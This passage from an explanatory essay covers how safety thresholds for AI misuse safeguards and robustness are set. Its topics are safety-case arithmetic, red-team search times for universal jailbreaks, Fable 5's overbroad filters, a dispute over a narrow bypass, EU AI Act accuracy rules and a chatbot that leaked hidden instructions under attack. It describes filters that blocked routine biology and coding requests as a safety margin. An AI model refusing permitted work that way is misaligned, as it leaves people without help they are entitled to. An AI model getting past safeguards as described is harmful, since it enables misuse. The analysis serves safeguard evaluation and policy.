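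Calculating the break-even attack rate used for fraud requires counts of attacks and losses, which hardly exist for weapons. Another approach is to start from the harm and work out how much effort it must take to get past the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* (2025) sets out five steps. The developer states which people must be prevented from doing what, describes the safeguards, collects and documents evidence that they work, plans how to keep assessing them after release, and finally argues that the evidence and the plan are good enough.

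A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind plans to use safety cases to show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low", according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to quantify this risk for a hypothetical developer.

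They begin with a limit T on the harm that the model may be expected to add in a year. Their attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Experts estimate the number of serious attempts per year (a), the harm done by a success (D), how long people are willing to keep trying, and the chance of success p(t) after t days of work. The expected harm is then

expected harm per year = a × D × average of p(t) over the time people are willing to spend

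The developer calculates this once for a world without the model and once for a world with the guarded model. The difference must be below T.

Red teamers supply the missing piece, E(r), the time it takes to get r dangerous requests past the safeguards. A novice who could make Q requests a day with an unguarded model would need r / Q days for r answers. With safeguards, the same progress takes

r / Q + E(r) days

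so safeguards work by delaying people until they give up. The red teamers have to be at least as able as the novices, with the same resources and good pay for success. Account bans count as extra time, which a separate test estimates.

A small example shows how a threshold follows. All its figures are assumed:

- Novices make 20 attempts a year, and a success does $1 billion of harm.
- The model may add at most $50 million of expected harm a year.
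- A novice needs 100 answers, can get five a day from an unguarded model, and then succeeds 5% of the time. With fewer answers, or without the model, nobody succeeds.
- Half of those still trying give up in every 30 working days.

Without safeguards, the 100 answers take 20 days. About 63% of novices last that long, so 3.15% of attempts succeed and the expected harm is $630 million a year. The limit of $50 million allows a success rate of 0.25%, which means that only 5% of novices may last to the end. Patience runs down to 5% after about 130 days, so the safeguards have to add at least

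130 − 20 = 110 working days

Safeguards that delay a novice by slightly more than a day for each answer would meet the acceptance threshold. Safeguards with a universal jailbreak that takes 30 days to find would not. The project would then take 50 days, and about 31% of novices would last that long, so the expected harm would be about $315 million. If someone publishes the jailbreak, the expected harm returns to $630 million.

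Testing for such a level takes a long time. Some attackers get lucky and find a jailbreak early, and they do most of the harm. If every hour of searching has the same small chance of success, the average search would have to take about 500 working days, or 4,000 hours, to keep the harm below the limit. By the zero-failure bound from the section on phone locks, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 12,000 hours of red teaming without a universal jailbreak. The estimated 4,720 hours spent on the 2025 prototype would be well short of that.

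The threshold also depends on guesses. In this example, making a success ten times as harmful raises the required delay from 110 days to about 210. Doubling people's patience raises it to about 240, and patience is probably the hardest of these quantities to estimate. Clymer and colleagues call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They recommend cautious estimates but warn that too much caution would burden companies needlessly. The calculation still makes some published results easier to judge. For example, the $14,000 that two models withstood on the leaderboard is less than half of what Clymer and colleagues' novice may have to spend.

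### Time to respond

A developer can also tolerate a weaker filter by repairing it quickly. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly appeared and made the safeguards useless. The expected harm took three months to pass the limit, because novices need time to use what they get. A developer who always fixes the problem or restricts access within one month would therefore stay below the limit. The three months depend on the example settings, and they chose the one month arbitrarily.

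In the example above, a novice who starts on the day a jailbreak becomes public needs 20 working days to get all 100 answers, so a repair within that time stops all newcomers. Someone who already has 80 of the answers needs only four more days. The repair time includes the time taken to notice the jailbreak, so red teaming has to continue after release.

The method fails when a few answers are enough to do serious harm, because any repair would come too late. Clymer and colleagues do not solve this problem. It matters most for cyberattacks, where an attacker can use a single working exploit immediately.

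Anthropic reasons similarly about Fable 5 but has not published a number. It thinks that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to develop that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. To help detect them, it keeps all traffic on the model for 30 days, so some of the robustness comes from giving business customers less privacy.

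### Sending requests to a weaker model

When Fable 5's filters flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one that looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the June 2026 launch) answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Routing flagged requests to a weaker model makes a false alarm less harmful, because the user gets a worse answer instead of none. By the cut-off rule from the section on eye screening, if a wrongful refusal is 1/10,000 as bad as a missed attack, the filter should flag any request whose odds of being dangerous exceed 1 to 10,000. If routing makes a false alarm a tenth as bad, the cut-off falls to 1 to 100,000. Routing therefore justifies accepting more false alarms, provided that the weaker model can't cause the same damage.

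Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that its filters block some requests the company knows are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", and that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Users soon complained, and Silicon Canals reported that routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer were going to a weaker model.

Although the average was under 5% and a programmer might never have noticed the filter, a biologist could hardly use the model. Anthropic confirmed in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed everyone else by weeks or months. An update in August cut biology-related rerouting by about 85%, but queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker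 model. Anthropic offers some vetted researchers and security firms versions with fewer filters.

The 5% is also closer to the successor system's 0.05% than it looks, because the 5% is a share of sessions and the 0.05% is a share of requests. If every session had 100 exchanges and a filter had an independent 0.05% chance of flagging each one, it would interrupt 4.9% of sessions. Fable 5's filters also cover more subjects.

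Anthropic initially applied one group of restrictions, concerning the development of advanced language models, without telling users. It estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, it made them visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company explained that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so they have to block more harmless requests than hidden ones. Anthropic thus accepted more wrongful refusals in order to be open with users.

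### A dispute over one narrow bypass

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make it point out some software flaws and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that they could identify the same flaws. In its June 2026 statement on the suspension, Anthropic objected that if recalling a model over one narrow bypass became the general standard, it would stop all new releases.

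Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in that argument, but it is sound if the company's tests were right. A bypass that gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere adds no expected harm, so it cannot put a model over a limit based on harm. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter. The two sides had no agreed threshold. Anthropic and other companies have since proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them.

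The model returned on July 1 with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. This is a continuing inconvenience for customers, although Anthropic said the gap the filter closes was not dangerous.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 reports a wider safety margin for cybersecurity but fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It defines a false positive as a use that "the classifier is not intended to block". The count may therefore leave out harmless requests that were refused because they fell inside the margin, since the company meant to block them.

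## The "appropriate level" required by the EU AI Act

Anthropic decided for itself how wide to make its filters' safety margin and which refusals to count as mistakes. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 leaves similar decisions to companies that develop high-risk AI systems, but requires them to document their reasons.

### What Article 15 requires, and from when

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their life. A system is high-risk if it serves one of the purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education or law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is part of a product, such as an MRI scanner, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law.

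The Act uses "accuracy" and "robustness" differently from most machine-learning research. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) quotes the European Commission's explanation that accuracy means a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed", which may differ from the share of answers it gets right. Robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Adversarial examples fall under cybersecurity, so a model that copes with bad lighting but not with attackers could meet the robustness requirement and still breach the cybersecurity requirement.

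The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, has to document how it tested the system. Annex IV of the Act requires it to list its metrics, explain why they suit the system, and give the expected accuracy overall and for particular groups of people. The provider must also record any trade-offs it made to meet the Act's requirements, which should include accuracy given up for robustness. Producing this documentation can be difficult for a company that builds on someone else's model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) points out that the maker of a recruitment tool remains responsible for it even if the supplier of the underlying language model withholds the technical information needed to show compliance.

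In most cases the provider checks its own compliance. Some systems need an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has approved. Once a system is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can inspect it and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

Amendments published in July 2026 postponed these requirements. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the new timetable covers the part of the Act that contains Article 15. Many papers still give the original date of August 2026.

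### What the standards are meant to add

The Act sets no numerical level because EU product-safety laws usually state only the result a product must achieve. Technical details go into harmonised standards, which are easier to revise. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these at the Commission's request. Providers don't have to use them, but if they do, their system is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standards cover.

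Tamponi and colleagues note that the Commission asked for concrete, verifiable specifications and at least a range of technical options for providers to choose from. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think the standards will instead describe procedures and leave providers to decide what performance is acceptable, partly because experts in most fields don't agree on acceptable error rates.

CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, which is one reason for the postponement. According to the European Parliament, the only harmonised standard available by October 2026 was on quality management.

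The two bodies had planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in prEN 18229-2, and AESIA's *Robustness guideline*, a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, still refers providers to that standard. But Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July list from Luxembourg, lists that number as a standard on transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry from the German standards body, shows that work on separate standards for accuracy (prEN 18229-4) and robustness (prEN 18229-5) began on 4 August 2026.

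prEN 18229-2 sets no level of robustness, and work on the standard that might set one has barely started. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy standard as "not specific to any particular sector", which makes numerical minimums unlikely there. Another draft, prEN 18282, covers attacks. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* lists adversarial examples within that draft's scope, and CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) records that public comment on it closed in July 2026.

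The international ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks is further along, but it sets no level either. Part 1 is an overview of methods, which Europe adopted as a technical report in 2023. Part 2 covers mathematical proofs and had not become a European standard when Tamponi and colleagues reviewed the series in November 2025. Part 3 covers statistical tests. The draft that ISO (2025) circulated in December 2025 requires an organisation to set a threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the context and existing good practice, and to justify the choice in its documentation.

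A provider could exploit this procedure. If it sets no threshold at the outset, the draft lets it set one during development "considering a baseline performance evaluation", so it can measure the model's performance before choosing the threshold.

One of the draft's tests can also favour the worse system. Under this test, a system is robust if its performance falls by less than a set limit when conditions change. If the limit is five percentage points, a system that falls from 85% to 81% passes, while one that falls from 95% to 88% fails, although the second is better in both conditions. A limit on the drop therefore makes sense only with a minimum for performance in the changed conditions.

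### Four choices behind an accuracy claim, and their counterparts

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices behind any claim that a model is accurate enough: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what threshold to accept. Their example is a program that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of moles. They don't extend the analysis to robustness.

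Part of the comparison comes from Tamponi and colleagues, who divide robustness into "robustness of what", the performance that has to stay stable, and "robustness to what", the changes the system has to withstand. Neither paper matches these ideas to the four choices, so the pairing in the table is an inference. The last column gives the source of each counterpart.

| Choice for accuracy | Counterpart for robustness | Basis |
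|---|---|---|
| Metric: which errors count | Which performance has to stay stable ("of what") | Tamponi and colleagues |
| Balance: how much weight each metric gets | How much weight each kind of change gets, and how much clean accuracy to give up | Mostly inference |
| Measurement: test data that represent real use, with a margin of error | Which changes to test ("to what"), and how hard to search for failures | "To what" from Tamponi and colleagues, the rest inference |
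| Threshold: how good is good enough | How large a drop or failure rate to tolerate, and for how large a change | Tolerance from Tamponi and colleagues and the ISO draft, size of change inference |

Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a video filter for children. Letting a harmful video through is worse than blocking a harmless one, so the metric that has to stay stable is the share of approved videos that are harmless.

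The choice of metric can change whether a system counts as robust. Suppose a melanoma program examines 1,000 moles, of which 20 are malignant. In sharp photographs, it finds 18 of the melanomas and correctly clears 882 of the 980 harmless moles, for an accuracy of 90%. In blurred photographs, it finds only 10 melanomas but clears 931 harmless moles, so its accuracy rises to 94.1%. The program is robust to blur if judged by overall accuracy, but it is dangerous because its sensitivity, the share of melanomas it finds, falls from 90% to 50%.

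**Balance.** A provider with several metrics can report them separately or combine them into one score. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that a combined score hides the judgement that went into it. A common one is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is another name for sensitivity. A program with 50% precision and 90% recall scores 64%. So does one with 75% precision and 56% recall, although it misses more than four times as many melanomas. Separate figures make the judgement visible, but somebody then has to set a threshold for each.

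Robustness gives the provider more to balance. The ISO draft requires testers to measure each kind of change separately where possible, and then to test "meaningful combinations". Eight kinds of change have 247 combinations of two or more, so the provider has to decide which are meaningful. Averaging the results could hide a very bad one, just as averaging over different fake fingers can hide one that often unlocks a phone. To balance robustness against clean accuracy, a provider can use the break-even formula from the section on fraud.

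A test set for accuracy should represent the people and conditions that the system will meet. A test set with the right share of women and the right share of black patients can still contain too few black women to show how well the system works for them. If a provider puts some of a patient's photographs in the training set and others in the test set, it will learn little about performance on new patients. The provider can compare its accuracy test set with the patients who actually turn up, but it has no similar way to check which changes a robustness test should cover when those changes are very rare or chosen by an attacker.

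Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of programs that detect disease in medical images. One study tested a kidney-cancer program against six kinds of attack. The other trained a tuberculosis program on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Tamponi and colleagues conclude that small differences in intended use lead to very different tests. The tests do differ, but this doesn't show that each study chose the right ones for its purpose. Hospitals using the kidney program will also replace their scanners, and someone could tamper with a chest X-ray, so each program may also need the kind of test used on the other. A provider can likewise choose its own tests, and could pick the changes that its model happens to handle well.

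Chance can also decide the result, as with Android's limits on fakes. Under the ISO draft, testers checking a system against one kind of change compare the measured failure rate with the threshold, without a margin for sampling error.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues set the threshold by first considering what the system replaces. If the melanoma program takes over a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, it should do better than the dermatologist. If it only helps general practitioners decide whom to refer, a lower level may be enough. If the procedure is entirely new, the provider has no comparison and must judge directly how much harm is acceptable. Similar comparisons could help set the accuracy thresholds for eye-screening devices.

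For robustness, Tamponi and colleagues argue that the acceptable drop in performance should be smaller where the risk is higher, but they don't explain how to turn a risk into a number. Comparison with existing practice probably helps less here. A hospital may know how many melanomas its dermatologists find, but not how many they would find in blurred photographs, because a dermatologist who can't see a mole clearly looks again. The provider also has to state how large a change the system must withstand, since a test with only slight blur is easy to pass.

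### A threshold based on the provider's own claim

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose a formula for turning "appropriate" into a number. It is part of a set of automatic checks that a company runs before releasing a system, each linked to an article of the Act. For robustness, the share of tests that the system passes must reach

threshold = max( minimum, claimed level − tolerance )

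The minimum comes from outside the company, for example from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. The claimed level is the robustness that the provider stated in its technical documentation, and the tolerance is the largest shortfall from it that the provider declares acceptable. With a minimum of 80%, a claim of 90% and a tolerance of five points,

threshold = max( 80%, 90% − 5% ) = 85%

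The software records all three numbers and their sources, so an inspector can see how the provider arrived at 85% and dispute any part of it. The formula also catches a system that gets worse after an update. If its pass rate falls from 90% to 83%, the release fails, even though 83% is above the outside minimum.

But an inspector who can see the numbers still needs a reason to accept them. The formula doesn't show why 80% is enough, why the tolerance is five points rather than two, or whether the chosen tests resemble what the system will face. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that their method makes the subjectivity "auditable, not eliminated".

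The provider also controls two of the three numbers. The table shows what happens to a system that passes 83% of its tests when the minimum is 80%.

| Claimed level | Tolerance | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 points | 85% | Fails |
| 87% | 5 points | 82% | Passes |
| 85% | 5 points | 80% | Passes |
| 90% | 10 points | 80% | Passes |
| 70% | 5 points | 80% | Passes |

The provider can make the same system pass by lowering its claim or widening its tolerance. With a tolerance of five points, any claim of 85% or lower leaves the outside minimum as the public's only protection. Paul and Nandy would base that minimum on the state of the art. This justifies it by current practice, as Google does for its 7% limit on fake fingerprints.

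A provider that makes modest claims does risk losing sales. The Act requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and robustness, so a hospital can compare products and buy the one with the better figures. This pressure is weaker for recruitment software, because employers buy it but many of the errors affect applicants. If a level measured by an independent laboratory replaced the provider's claim, the provider would have no incentive to understate it, but would still choose the tolerance.

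Paul and Nandy's case study shows how much the result depends on the threshold, the claimed level and the tolerance. They ran 200 attacks on a chatbot that gives regulated advice. It revealed its hidden instructions in 23% of them and gave prohibited advice in 8%. They count both as failures but don't state any of the three numbers. The company had done no adversarial testing before, so it may have had no claimed level to put into the formula. With the 85% threshold from the example, the chatbot would have failed on hidden instructions, with a pass rate of 77%, but passed on prohibited advice, with 92%. A regulator might well think that an 8% failure rate is too high for prohibited advice.

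### Numbers for each sector

Because the outside minimum matters so much, regulators or standards bodies could set one for each sector. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that "uniform thresholds cannot work" because high-risk systems are so varied and every threshold involves a judgement about harm. This is a convincing argument against a single number for all high-risk AI, and to some extent against one number per sector, because the melanoma program needs a different threshold depending on whether it replaces a dermatologist or helps a general practitioner. Tamponi and colleagues also warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months, so an official number could soon be out of date. A provider that has met an official minimum also has less reason to improve further.

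Tamponi and colleagues nevertheless want standards for each domain, built on the general ones. They fear that purely general standards would leave so much to interpretation that compliance would become superficial. Each domain's standard would list the changes that matter there and advise on tests, and providers could add new methods to a shared repository. They ask for guidance on choosing thresholds but do not ask regulators to set them.

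There is a good case for setting official thresholds in some fields. A provider that sets its own threshold can save money at other people's expense, like a bank whose customers bear the fraud losses. Without an official figure, an inspector who thinks a documented 80% is too low has little basis for challenging it. A small company may not have the data to work out a threshold. The FIDO Alliance's levels for fingerprint and face sensors show that an industry can agree on numbers, as well as on which attacks to test and how large the test should be.

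Those sensors are an easy case, though, because they all do the same job and everyone agrees on what counts as a failure. Melanoma detection is fairly similar, since a biopsy can usually settle whether the program was right. A regulator could set one minimum for programs that replace a dermatologist and a lower one for programs that assist a general practitioner, and publish the harms it weighed so that others can challenge the figures. In recruitment, people disagree about who should have been on the shortlist, so a required accuracy of 90% would mean little. A regulator could still limit how often a candidate's ranking may change when only the layout of the CV is different.
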